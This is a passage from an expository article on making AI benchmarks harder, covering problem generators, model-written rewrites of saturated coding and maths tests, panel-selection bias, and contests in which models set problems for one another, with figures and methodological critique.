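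A puzzle can also be hard when its answer is short. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested models on 21 logic puzzles played on a grid, such as Sudoku, at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 solved 83.8% at the lowest level, 58.1% at the level described as normal for people and 5.7% at the level described as hard for people. Three open models solved between 0% and 1% of the hardest puzzles. Kimi K2 solved only 1% of them even though it wrote an average of 61,000 tokens on them. A completed Sudoku has 81 cells, far fewer than the 255 moves needed for the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so the length of the answer can't explain most of these failures. The drop appears to come from the deductions that the puzzles require. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and newer models may well do better.

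### What to write and what to generate

People can write questions on subjects for which nobody knows how to write a generator. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not suit tasks that need extensive specialist knowledge or creativity. Testing whether a model can help with biology research requires biologists to write the questions, and the collection will be small, expensive and possibly out of date within two years.

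A generator is the better choice for a controlled comparison because the tester can change one property at a time, replace leaked problems at almost no cost, and add problems wherever the difficulty scale has a gap. The main expense is then running the models. NPPC's main experiment required 10,800 attempts from each model, which cost $10 for GPT-4o-mini and $522 for o3-mini (about five cents per attempt).

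It is harder to show that these problems are relevant to other work. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between scores on NPPC and on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions. But the nine models they compared ranged from weak to strong, and most tests of reasoning would rank such a group similarly. The correlation doesn't show that a leading model that beats another on 3SAT would also do better on scientific work.

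A tester can combine the two methods by asking specialists to choose problem families that matter in their field and then generating the instances by rule. Before using the instances, the tester should run a standard solver on each one to confirm that a solution exists and measure how much search it takes. Increasing the search required while keeping answers about the same length makes it easier to tell a failure of reasoning from a slip in writing out a long answer. Each model should attempt the problems both with and without code, since an instance that is hard to solve in writing may take only a few lines of code.

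## Rewriting solved problems into harder ones

Writing hard problems by hand is slow, and a generator covers only the kinds of problem that someone has programmed. Testers can instead have a language model rewrite hundreds of problems from a saturated benchmark, called seed problems, into harder ones. The seed problems are useful because they already have clear statements and working answer keys. Testers then have to find out whether scores fall because the new problems are harder, because some are faulty, or because of how they chose which ones to keep.

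### From an old solution to a new problem

*BenchEvolver* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrites programming problems from LiveCodeBench, on which leading models now average above 90%. Each problem has a statement, a reference solution (a program that solves it) and hidden tests. The writing model first changes the reference solution into a program that needs a different method. It then writes a statement describing the new program, and a second program that produces test inputs. Software runs the new solution on those inputs to get the expected outputs.

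One seed problem, "Copy Arrays", gives the solver a list of numbers and a permitted range for each position. The solver must count the lists that stay within the ranges and have the same differences between neighbours as the original. Any such list is the original with the same number, d, added to every entry. Each range limits d to an interval, so the answer is the number of values that lie in every interval. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with ranges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, d can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2.

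The writing model replaced subtraction with XOR, an operation that compares the binary digits of two numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The first number in the list, x, still determines all the others, but the permitted values of x no longer form an unbroken range. If x XOR 1 has to lie between 1 and 2, for example, x can be 0 or 3 but not 1 or 2. The old method therefore fails, and the solver has to work through the numbers one binary digit at a time. The new problem statement is about as long as the old one.

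Before any target model attempts the new problem, two more solvers check it using only the statement. One writes a brute-force program, which tries every possibility and is slow but simple. The other works out the answers to the sample inputs. If both agree with the reference solution, the problem passes. If not, the system repairs whichever part seems wrong, and rejects the problem if three repairs don't help. The brute-force program also runs on the hidden tests, but it can't finish the largest ones, so an error that appears only there can go undetected.

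Two target models then attempt the problem four times each. The system keeps the problem only if they fail clearly more often than they did on the seed. A model judge also rejects near-copies and artificial difficulty. A kept problem becomes the starting point for the next round. The writing model also receives a record of what worked and what failed, so that it doesn't repeat an idea.

The models that rewrote the problems scored lower on their own versions than on the seed problems. This can happen because the writer starts with the method, which a solver has to work out from the problem statement. The writer therefore doesn't have to be stronger than the models being tested, and its problems can also be used to train it.

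### Why the solution comes first

A model that writes the problem statement first must then solve the problem to produce the answer key. Harder problems are more likely to have wrong keys, and selecting for difficulty raises the share of wrong keys further, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate problems have wrong keys and every model fails them, while 20% of the rest are hard enough to keep. The tester keeps 50 problems with wrong keys and 190 with correct ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

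Even a small edit can make the original answer key wrong. *HARDEN* (2026), which searches for harder versions of existing test cases, gives the example of changing the fiscal period in a financial question. Models may score lower on the edited question, but the correct answer may also have changed.

When the solution is written before the problem statement, at least one program is certain to produce the expected outputs. The main remaining risk is that the statement describes a different problem from the one the program solves. Solvers who see only the statement can often detect this mismatch, but they are less useful when one model does every step and makes the same mistake each time.

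Wu and colleagues tested whether it is better to write the solution or the problem statement first, using 65 seeds and GPT-5.4-mini as the writer. A judge, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, considered 97.7% of the accepted problems valid when the writer began with the solution, and 79.3% when it began with the statement. The solution-first method also produced at least one accepted problem for 45 seeds, compared with 29 for the statement-first method. When the solution-first method ran without the record of earlier attempts, it produced at least one for only 37 seeds and validity was 86.2%, so the record mattered too. These rates come from one writer and a model judge, but the drop in faulty problems from about one in five to one in forty is large enough to matter to test builders.

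The check is weaker where brute force is impossible. For SciCode, a collection of scientific programming tasks, the system had a model try to solve each new task from its statement up to three times, and accepted the task if the best attempt passed at least half the tests. This can reveal missing information in the statement, but Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't establish that the science is correct. The share of tasks judged valid ranged from 88.9% to 98.2%, depending on the writer and the target models.

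Another way to keep the answer key correct is to leave the answer unchanged. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) rewrites only the statement, removing the cues that let a model recognise a textbook problem, and keeps the seed's answer, reference solver and tests. It uses matched pairs of problems, such as colouring a graph with three colours, which is NP-complete, and colouring one with two, which can be done quickly. Among the rewrites that pass its validity checks, it looks for the one that the most models fail after solving the seed. The required computation is unchanged, so these failures suggest that the models relied on recognising the problem.

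### LiveCodeBench-Plus

To build a benchmark for stronger models, Wu and colleagues began with medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems that their target models already solved reliably. Of 80 hard problems, 57 met this condition, and 43 of these led to 55 accepted rewrites. Another 23 medium problems led to 35 more rewrites. Human reviewers then checked the rewrites for correctness and quality. The researchers kept 64 that scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality and that eight models together solved in 5% to 75% of attempts. They added 27 difficult original problems, for a total of 91.

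| Model | Hard seeds | Rewritten hard problems | Change | LiveCodeBench-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.1% | 62.3% | −34.8 | 62.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.5% | 56.8% | −39.7 | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 49.7% | −45.1 | 54.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 87.8% | 50.5% | −37.3 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.7% | 23.2% | −60.5 | 27.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 82.0% | 43.2% | −38.8 | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.7% | 21.7% | −58.0 | 29.6% |
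| Qwen-3.7-Max | 74.4% | 58.6% | −15.8 | 47.5% |

Average pass@1 fell from 87.0% on the hard seeds to 45.7% on their rewrites, and from 96.5% to 69.6% for the medium problems. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 23 points on the hard seeds to 41 on their rewrites. On LiveCodeBench-Plus, scores range from 27.5% to 62.6%, but the top two models are still close. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini-3.1-Pro by 3.5 points, or about three of the 91 problems, which could easily be due to chance.

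### How much of the fall is built in

The researchers chose the hard seeds because GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro solved them, and kept the rewrites because the same two models failed them more often. The models' measured success rates would therefore fall somewhat even if rewriting made the problems no harder. Suppose each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and the system keeps any version with at most five successes in eight attempts. A version no harder than its seed would be kept 3.8% of the time. BenchEvolver drops a seed after four rejections in a row, and within four tries about 14% of seeds would produce an accepted problem by chance.

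The actual figure was 43 out of 57, or 75%, so luck can't be the main explanation. The other six models' results support this, since their scores fell by an average of 40.9 points on the hard problems, compared with 42.4 for the two target models. Four of the six come from the same two companies as the targets and may share their weaknesses. Of the other two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by more than either target and Qwen-3.7-Max by much less.

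The best evidence that the rewritten problems are harder comes from human reviewers rather than from models. Six competitive programming experts reviewed 207 rewritten problems alongside their seeds, without knowing which were which. They estimated each problem's difficulty on the scale used by Codeforces, a contest website, and the median rose from 1125 for the seeds to 2100 for the rewrites. Clarity ratings also rose, from 4.45 to 4.83 out of 5, so the added difficulty doesn't seem to come from confusing problem statements. The reviewed problems came from a wider pool than the final benchmark, but the same method produced both.

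Every problem in LiveCodeBench-Plus had to have an average success rate of at most 75% across the eight models, so those models could not average more than 75% on the whole test. Scores from a model not used to select the problems would give a fairer idea of the test's difficulty.

Selecting harder items can also change how models rank. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter easy items out of four tests, then ranked all 18 on the remaining items. Stronger filters left harder items, but nearly every model fell several places on the version it had filtered, and none rose. In the two tests with data on human agreement, people had also disagreed more about the right answers to the remaining items. On one of these two tests, no model scored above 45% after the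 strongest filter was applied, and guessing would score about 33%, so a few items were enough to change the ranking.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that a model that helps filter a benchmark can't benefit from its own vote if the tester reuses the same answers for scoring. Suppose a panel keeps every item that fewer than half its members solve. One member's vote matters only when the others are split so evenly that the item stays if that member fails it and goes if that member solves it. The vote can therefore only lower that member's score on the final test or leave it unchanged.

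On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, this penalty averaged 4.07 points with panels of eight models and 0.39 with panels of 96. When Li scored panel members on a second version of the prompts, using answers that had not counted towards the selection, the penalty was still about a third as large, because a model tends to fail the same problems again.

The bias may matter little for models that are unrelated to the panel. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Li compared 35 systems that scored clearly above guessing on the retained MMLU questions. Only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than with randomly chosen questions. When Li added systems descended from the panel models, 36 pairs reliably reversed order. In every such pair, the system that lost its lead was descended from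 a Llama-2 model, and the Llama-2 family had half the panel's votes.

### Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.4

Qwen-3.7-Max had the lowest score of the eight models on the hard seeds and the second highest on the rewrites. It went from 20.4 points behind GPT-5.4 to 8.9 points ahead. The order of the other seven models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of problems (1 would mean the same order). Including Qwen lowers the correlation to 0.45.

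Qwen may be unusually good at the categories of algorithm and data structure that the rewriting added. Human reviewers counted 30 categories in the rewritten problems, compared with 19 in the seeds. GPT-5.4 could also have been more familiar with the seeds, which were already public.

The way the researchers selected problems certainly put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. It was one of the two target models, so they used a hard seed problem only if GPT-5.4 did well on it, and kept the rewrite only if the two targets together did worse. This raised GPT-5.4's score on the seeds and lowered its score on the rewrites, while Qwen's results didn't affect either choice. For the medium problems, the targets were weaker models, and GPT-5.4 stayed ahead of Qwen on the rewrites, 74.3% to 67.1%.

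But selection against the targets can't explain most of the swing, because Qwen also gained ground on models that were not targets for the hard problems. It gained 19.0 points on GPT-5.5, 21.5 on Gemini-3.5-Flash and 23.0 on Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-5.4 lost roughly 6 to 10 points more to Qwen than these models did, which is about enough to explain why it fell behind Qwen but far less than the whole swing.

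Chance could also explain which of the two scored higher. With 55 problems, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of up to about 9.5 points, so a lead of 8.9 points is inconclusive. The swing is at least 2.4 times its standard error, even under cautious assumptions, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because it is the most striking result among 28 possible pairs.

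The test conditions are another possible cause. Wu and colleagues stopped every request after 600 seconds and ran the GPT models at medium reasoning effort to save time and money. More effort might have helped GPT-5.4 most on the rewritten problems. If Qwen reasons slowly, the time limit could explain its poor result on the hard seeds, but the limit should then have hurt it at least as much on harder problems, where it lost the least. A technical fault during the seed test would fit the scores better, but the published table doesn't confirm one.

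The evidence therefore doesn't show that Qwen is the better programmer. On LiveCodeBench-Plus as a whole, GPT-5.4 leads by 54.1% to 47.5%. The easiest next step would be to count the unfinished answers on the seeds. If they don't explain Qwen's low score, the researchers could repeat the rewriting with neither model on the selection panel and give both the same time and effort.

### Rewriting the instructions as well

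In BenchEvolver, the writing model's basic instructions stay the same throughout. *MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lets a model revise the procedure that produces the tests. In each round, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 writes tasks and programs to mark them, and two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, attempt the tasks. The agent studies the results and proposes several changes to its own instructions. A model judge rates the proposals, and the agent normally applies the best one before the next round. The search favours tests with a low average score and a large gap between the two models' scores.

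The researchers ran ten rounds on CodeContests, a collection of programming contest problems, and five on AIME 2024. Revising the instructions made the mathematics tasks much harder. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 90.0% on the original exam, 81.7% on tasks written under fixed instructions and 32.2% on tasks from the full method.

| Model | Coding seeds | Last coding round | Maths seeds | Last maths round |
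|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.5% | 83.9% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 58.6% | 29.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8% | 77.0% | 90.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 58.5% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

In coding, Sonnet 5 scored almost the same on the last round as on the seeds, while GPT-5.4's score halved, so the gap between them grew from 25 to 55 points. The search goal allows this, because lowering only the weaker model's score both widens the gap and reduces the average. Among the three models that did best on the new coding tasks, the range shrank from 14.7 points on the seeds to 8.2. Those are the models a tester needs to separate when replacing a saturated benchmark, and the new tasks separate them less well than the seeds did.

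The maths tasks became harder for the three reasoning models that took no part in the search. However, Sonnet 5 scored below all three on the original exam and above all three on the new tasks. It had written the new tasks, and the search favoured ones that it solved and GPT-5.4 did not. Selecting tasks this way can raise a participating model's score, whereas keeping only the tasks that a panel of models fails lowers the panel's scores. The set has only 30 tasks, so Sonnet 5's 10-point lead over Kimi-K2.5 is a difference of three tasks.

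Output length probably explains some of Kimi's fall. Its average output on the maths tasks doubled to 28,982 tokens, close to the limit of 32,000, so many of its answers may have been cut off before it reached a result.

A low score can reflect formatting errors rather than difficulty. In the first coding round, Sonnet 5 scored 30.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 25.8%, but 121 of the 180 results were formatting failures, such as an answer wrapped in explanatory text. Once the instructions required clear answer markers, the scores rose to 94.8% and 59.1%. A search based only on low scores would have selected the version with unclear instructions.

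Of the final coding tasks, 91% still had stricter output rules, so part of the remaining difficulty may come from following the format. Chen and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5, check whether each task was reasonable, measured the intended ability and had a reliable marking program. In the final round, 30% of the tasks failed at least one of these checks, which is a high rate for a published benchmark. The model agreed with human reviewers about 80% of the time.

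### Selection by several models, or by topic

*ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) tries to avoid targeting any single model. For each seed question, a language model describes the ability that the question tests and writes five new versions. A judge removes versions with wrong answers or a different purpose. Three models then attempt the rest, drawn from a pool of six so that all are used about equally. The hardest versions serve as examples for the next round, and after three rounds the system keeps the version on which the sampled models did worst.

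On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by an average of 33 points when three models were used in the selection and 24 points when one was used. Using several models therefore exposed more widely shared weaknesses. But the scores also moved closer together, although the paper's abstract reports better separation. Their average distance from the mean fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points on GSM8K, and from 8.5 to 7.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

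The study also reports a measure of fairness, which is higher when failures are spread evenly across models. It equals 100 minus the measure of separation, so one can improve only if the other gets worse. A high value means the models have similar scores, but it doesn't show whether selection disadvantaged a particular model. All six models belonged to the selection pool, so the study had no outside model for comparison.

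ArenaBencher starts from the question rather than from a solution, and it relies on a model to judge the new answer. Three human annotators found 96 of 100 sampled GSM8K rewrites correct. One of the other four asked for a comparison of speed and distance but left out the time, so it could not be solved. Even a 4% fault rate becomes important as models improve, because a model that could solve every sound problem would still fail the faulty ones.

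The earlier *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) searched for difficult topics instead of difficult versions of individual questions. A language model proposed topics and wrote questions using material that the tested models did not have, such as a Wikipedia article or a mathematical software library. This gave the question-writing model an advantage similar to the one BenchEvolver gets from an existing solution. The system tried five topics in each of eight rounds and used the scores on earlier topics to choose new ones. Each run cost about $15.

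It then chose among the topics by three measures. Difficulty was one minus the best model's accuracy. Separation was the average distance of the scores from their mean, the same measure that ArenaBencher later used. Novelty came from predicting each model's score from its results on existing tests:

novelty = 1 − rank correlation(predicted scores, actual scores)

The resulting tests produced 22% more model errors than human-written benchmarks and reduced the rank correlation by 27%. Gemini Pro, for instance, ranked sixth on average in existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production. About 5% of AutoBencher's items had errors, similar to the rate in human-made datasets.

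A random answer key would also score high on difficulty and novelty, so an unexpected ranking needs checking before anyone treats it as a discovery. As a protection against selection by chance, AutoBencher writes a new, larger set of questions after choosing a topic and doesn't filter them by whether a model failed them. The choice of topic can still favour or harm particular models, but chance successes and failures on the earlier questions no longer carry over into the final scores. Testers could do the same for rewriting by using one batch of questions to choose a method and a fresh batch to measure its effect.

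### Checks before using a rewritten test

1. Keep some models out of the selection entirely, and base claims about difficulty on their scores. A close relative of a selection model is not a clean substitute. If the tester has to rank the selection models too, they should make new attempts and appear separately. Li recommends publishing the panel's members, the selection rule and the result for every item.
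2. Have people with the relevant skill review the accepted problems without knowing which are seeds. They should solve at least a sample from the statement alone, starting with the problems that almost every model fails.
3. Compare the ranking with those from independent tests of the same ability. Some disagreement is welcome, but if one model moves a long way, check for unfinished answers and format errors, then repeat the selection with a different panel.
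4. Report error bars for the differences between models as well as for their scores. Several rewrites of one seed are not independent evidence, so the calculation should treat them as a group. Check separation among the strongest models in particular, since a wide range over the whole table may come from the weak ones.

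## Having models set problems for one another

BenchEvolver and MetaBench-Harness have one model write problems for others to solve. In a contest, every model writes problems for its rivals and attempts theirs. The hope is that such a test will get harder without further human work, because stronger entrants will write harder problems. Three projects from 2026 have tried this, and two cite a mathematical duel held in Venice in 1535.

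### Fior against Tartaglia

Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each left thirty problems with a notary and had forty or fifty days to solve the other's. Whoever solved more would win. History News Network adds that the stakes included a tavern dinner for every problem a contestant failed to solve.

Fior was a pupil of Scipione dal Ferro, who had found a method for certain cubic equations but never published it. According to Katscher, all thirty of Fior's problems were of one type, x³ + px = q, while Tartaglia's covered different questions in algebra and geometry. Tartaglia worked out the general rule eight days before the solutions were due, then solved the whole set within two hours. In most accounts Fior solved none of Tartaglia's problems, though MacTutor's *Niccolò Tartaglia* says only that he made little headway.

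The notary did not have to be a mathematician, since the contestants supplied both the problems and the skill. But thirty problems that can all be solved by one method test little more than a single problem would. The contestants may have foreseen this, because the terms quoted in MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan* required thirty problems "each of a different kind". Tartaglia's perfect score showed that he was the better mathematician that day, but not how much harder Fior's problems would have had to be for him to fail.

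### MathDuels, step by step

In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) held a contest of this kind among 19 entrants, with some models entered twice, once at high and once at low reasoning effort. Each entrant wrote 30 problems, five in each of six areas of mathematics.

A model writes each problem in three stages. It first writes a prompt that asks for a hard problem in the given area. It then answers its own prompt with a problem and an answer key, which must be a single mathematical expression. Finally, it turns the problem into a variant that needs deeper reasoning. Every other competing model attempts this variant, and software checks whether each answer is equivalent to the key.

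If any solver's answer differs from the key, a verifier model reads the problem, the key and the solvers' answers with their reasoning. It decides whether the problem has a unique solution and picks the correct answer. This can save a good problem that has a wrong key. For example, Kimi-K2.5 set the problem of counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Its key was 199, but the correct answer is 98, which 16 solvers found. The verifier corrected the key and kept the problem. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems, leaving 559.

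Xu and colleagues then fit a Rasch model to 10,062 attempts to estimate the solvers' abilities and the problems' difficulties together. They convert both to a scale like the one used in chess, on which a solver rated 400 points above a problem has a 91% chance of solving it. A model's author rating is the average difficulty of the problems it wrote. If the model gave a wrong answer key for a problem, that problem's difficulty is capped at the average for the problems it keyed correctly. The overall rating gives equal weight to solving problems and writing them.

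| Entrant | Solver rating | Author rating | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 2047 | 1427 | 1737 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 2043 | 1307 | 1675 |
| Grok 4.20, high effort | 1950 | 1020 | 1485 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1264 | 1226 | 1245 |

Solving problems and writing them are related but distinct skills, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 between the two ratings across all 19 entrants. Grok 4.20 is the seventh-best solver and the worst writer, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort is the worst solver and the eighth-best writer. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first overall because of its writing, and GPT-5.4 would overtake it if writing counted for less than about a quarter of the total. The error margins of their overall ratings overlap.

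The hardest problems were often the most simply worded. GPT-5.2 wrote an algebraic topology question full of specialist vocabulary, and 17 entrants solved it. Only 11 solved another of its questions, which asked how many ways the corners of a 12-sided polygon can be coloured under a few simple restrictions. An expert can see from the topology question which tools to use, but anyone solving the colouring problem has to find a way to count.

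### Whether stronger entrants bring harder problems

To test this, Xu and colleagues measured how often at least one of the three best earlier solvers failed a problem set by the two newest entrants, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort. This happened on 27.6% of their problems, compared with 8.0% of those set by the other 17 entrants.

The paper attributes 275 problems to these two newcomers, but each entrant wrote 30, so the two can have at most 60 between them. The full ranking in the appendix also uses 30 problems per entrant and 559 in total. The percentages fit a count of 58, since 16 of 58 is 27.6% and 40 of the remaining 501 is 8.0%. But 76 of 275 is also 27.6%, so we can't tell from the percentages where the 275 came from. If the true count is 58, the 95% interval for the newcomers runs from about 18% to 40%, which is still well above 8%, so the discrepancy doesn't change the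 finding.

It is less clear what the finding means, because the comparison group includes many weak authors. Comparing the newcomers with the best earlier authors would be fairer. GPT-5.4's author rating is only 46 points above GPT-5.2's, so Gemini 3.1 Pro probably accounts for most of the newcomers' advantage. One unusually good author is weak evidence that difficulty generally keeps up with ability.

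Better prompting also made the problems harder. Xu and colleagues had the four strongest problem-writing models write problems with one, two or all three stages, and counted errors in 432 attempts under each condition.

| How the model writes | Error rate | Error rate if solvers can run code |
|---|---|---|
| Problem written directly | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Model writes its own prompt first | 9.5% | 6.9% |
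| Model also makes the problem harder | 25.0% | 21.1% |

Running code helps solvers only a little, so little of the added difficulty is arithmetic. This is useful to anyone building such a contest, but it differs from the effect Xu and colleagues claim for new entrants, because the same four models wrote all the problems.

Even with all three stages, 39% of the valid problems didn't distinguish between the solvers, because every solver got them right. These problems also make the author ratings partly arbitrary. In the Rasch model, the estimated difficulty of a problem that everyone solves falls to minus infinity unless a penalty on extreme values keeps it finite, and the strength of that penalty affects how far apart the author ratings are.

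Most of the pool's problems are also easy for the best solvers. Gemini 3.1 Pro set the hardest problems on average, but on the fitted scale GPT-5.4 would solve a problem of average difficulty from that set about 98% of the time. The harder problems in Gemini's set still give some information about GPT-5.4, but a contest with a stronger solver and the same problem-setters would be close to its ceiling.

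GPT-5.4 at high effort was both the highest-rated solver and the verifier that decided which answers were right. If it made the same mistake in both roles, it would mark its own answer correct and its rivals' answers wrong. Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two models chose the same answer for 99.4% of the problems that both kept. They disagreed on two problems, and each was wrong once. A large bias in the marking is therefore unlikely.

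The 97.5% agreement on which problems to exclude is less reassuring than it looks, because two verifiers that each rejected a few problems at random would agree almost as often. That rate still leaves about ten disagreements, nearly as many as the 11 problems that the main run excluded. The second verifier was also a leading contestant, so an outside model or a mathematician would have been a better check.

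### The Token Games

A contest doesn't need a model as verifier if the problem itself contains the check. In *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), a puzzle is a short program that takes an input and returns true or false, and the solver must find an input that makes it return true. The proposer must submit such an input with the puzzle. If the proposer's own input fails, it loses the round. If the input works and the opponent can't find one, the proposer scores. If the opponent does find one, the round is a draw. The models then swap roles. Both see the earlier puzzles and results, so they can adapt.

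In the larger of two published tournaments, 18 entrants played 918 duels of 14 rounds each. Proposers failed to score in 83.7% of rounds. In 28.2% their own solution was wrong, and in the rest the opponent solved the puzzle.

| Entrant | Rivals' valid puzzles solved | Own solution wrong | Rounds won as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 9.7% | 38.2% |
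| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 3.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 20.8% | 74.8% | 0.1% |

The stronger models differ more as proposers than as solvers. The scores of the first four models in the table span 13 points for solving and 32 for proposing. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are nearly tied as solvers, but GPT-5.5 is 22 points behind as a proposer. This does not fit the theory that newer models set harder problems, since GPT-5.5 is the later model. Within a duel, however, the puzzles did get harder. The share of valid puzzles that the opponent failed to solve rose from 16% in the first round to 26% in the last.

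Penalizing models for giving a wrong solution to their own puzzle keeps impossible puzzles out, but it also punishes mistakes that have little to do with puzzle design. The models worked without running code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one round because it multiplied large numbers incorrectly. GPT-5.5 lost another because it misremembered one digit of a 64-digit constant. In an earlier tournament among ten models, GPT-5.2 at its default setting gave a wrong solution to 97.8% of its own puzzles and finished last, although it ranked third of the ten on Humanity's Last Exam. Solvers also lost rounds over trivial errors. Claude Opus 4.8 once found exactly the intended answer but got no credit because it enclosed the answer in formatting marks.

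Luck affects single duels less than these examples suggest. Henniger and Poesia played every pairing three times with the same model going first. The result was the same all three times in 61% of pairings, and the winner changed in 18%.

### Environment Duels

*Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), which shares several authors with MathDuels, uses interactive tasks instead of single questions. Nine models each wrote ten small text games, or environments, in which the player has at most 24 actions to explore, discover how things work and reach a goal. In one game, the player manages a damaged cooling system with an unreliable temperature probe and too few spares to replace every suspect part.

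The author also writes a hint, aiming for a game that capable players lose without the hint and win with it. Every model plays every game, including its own, from four starting positions, both with and without the hint. The author then sees records of how others played and may revise the game or the hint once. The contest took 12,960 plays, including the replay after these revisions.

The revisions made the games harder in the intended way. The average success rate without the hint fell from 84.9% to 78.5%, while the rate with the hint stayed near 92%. The benefit of the hint therefore roughly doubled, from 6.3 to 13.4 percentage points.

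Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the best solvers, but three smaller models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, wrote the hardest games. Jin and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek did well because its developers trained it on large numbers of tasks written by models. They report that the two strongest solvers revised their games least. Across all nine models, though, solving ability was almost unrelated to how much harder the games became after revision (rank correlation of 0.10).

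Jin and colleagues compared each pair of models by how often each solved the other's games. The results gave a consistent ranking, with no case in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Claude Opus 5 won all eight of its matchups. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came second, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it solved 92% of Sol's games while Sol solved 75% of DeepSeek's.

### The argument that a contest cannot saturate

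All three projects present contests as a way to avoid saturation. Henniger and Poesia make the strongest claim, that their test is designed so that it can't be saturated, because a new model can always outdo the old ones by posing harder problems. Jin and colleagues write that their benchmark's ceiling rises with its strongest author. Contests are also cheap to renew. The larger Token Games tournament cost $2,348 and Environment Duels about $5,400, while the prizes alone for Humanity's Last Exam cost $500,000.

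Harder problems help only if some entrant can write them, with correct answers, and its rivals fail them. Suppose two models each solve 99% of the other's problems and each writes 30. The chance that neither misses any is 0.99^60, or 55%, so more than half of their duels would end in a perfect draw. The models would be tied near the ceiling, as they would be on a saturated fixed test.

The leading solvers are already near that point. GPT-5.4 missed 5 of the 455 valid puzzles it faced in The Token Games. In the earlier tournament, GPT-5.2 Pro solved all 30 of its puzzles. In Environment Duels, Claude Opus 5 failed at least once in only ten of the 90 games. None of these papers tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may be better at both setting and solving problems. If they have improved less at setting problems than at solving them, a contest between them would produce mostly draws.

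The ability to write problems still separated models whose solving scores were close. A contest therefore stays useful longer than a test of solving alone, if testers want to measure problem writing. Someone who wants to know which model will answer questions better can't simply use the author rating instead.

#### Valid problems that rivals fail

The main limit on all three designs is the difficulty of writing a valid problem, and they handle errors differently. Xu and colleagues check a problem after at least one solver has missed it, and they let the model that wrote it keep some credit even if its own answer was wrong. The Token Games gives no credit in that case. In *LivingArena* (2026), a related contest in which models question one another and adapt to earlier answers, a panel of judges approves the reference answer and checking procedure before the opponent sees the question.

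In Environment Duels, the model that writes a game reviews it in a fresh session, and a program checks that the game runs. After the contest, two models and a human reviewer examined every starting position that all nine players had failed, with or without the hint. Only three of the 360 positions fit that description, and all three were faulty. They came from two games. One didn't show players the deadlines they needed until it was too late to use them, and the other's description of a temperature rule didn't match its code.

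So no valid starting position defeated all nine models. The audit would miss a faulty game if even one player won it by luck or a good guess. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which wrote the three faulty instances, are two of the three authors with the hardest games. Some of their apparent skill at writing hard games may come from other unclear rules, and reviewing a random sample of their games would show how much.

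#### Relative ability

A contest measures models relative to the other entrants. If every model improved equally at solving and writing problems, the results could stay the same. Average scores also depend on who takes part. If a tenth author added ten games to Environment Duels that everyone won, the nine models' average success rate without hints would rise from 78.5% to about 81%, even though none of them had improved.

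Xu and colleagues fix one model's solver rating at 1500, and Henniger and Poesia fix another's at 1000. This keeps the ratings from drifting, but does not show what a model with a given rating can do outside the contest. *Reevaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly questions whether higher ratings on public leaderboards reflect progress across the skills people care about.

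One remedy is to keep the old problems and give them to new models, which the Rasch fit in MathDuels makes straightforward. Another is to compare the rankings with those from other tests. Solver ratings in The Token Games had rank correlations of 0.87 with GPQA Diamond and 0.82 with Humanity's Last Exam. But the models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, and, as with NPPC, high correlations are easy to get when models differ so much in ability.

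#### Obscure problems

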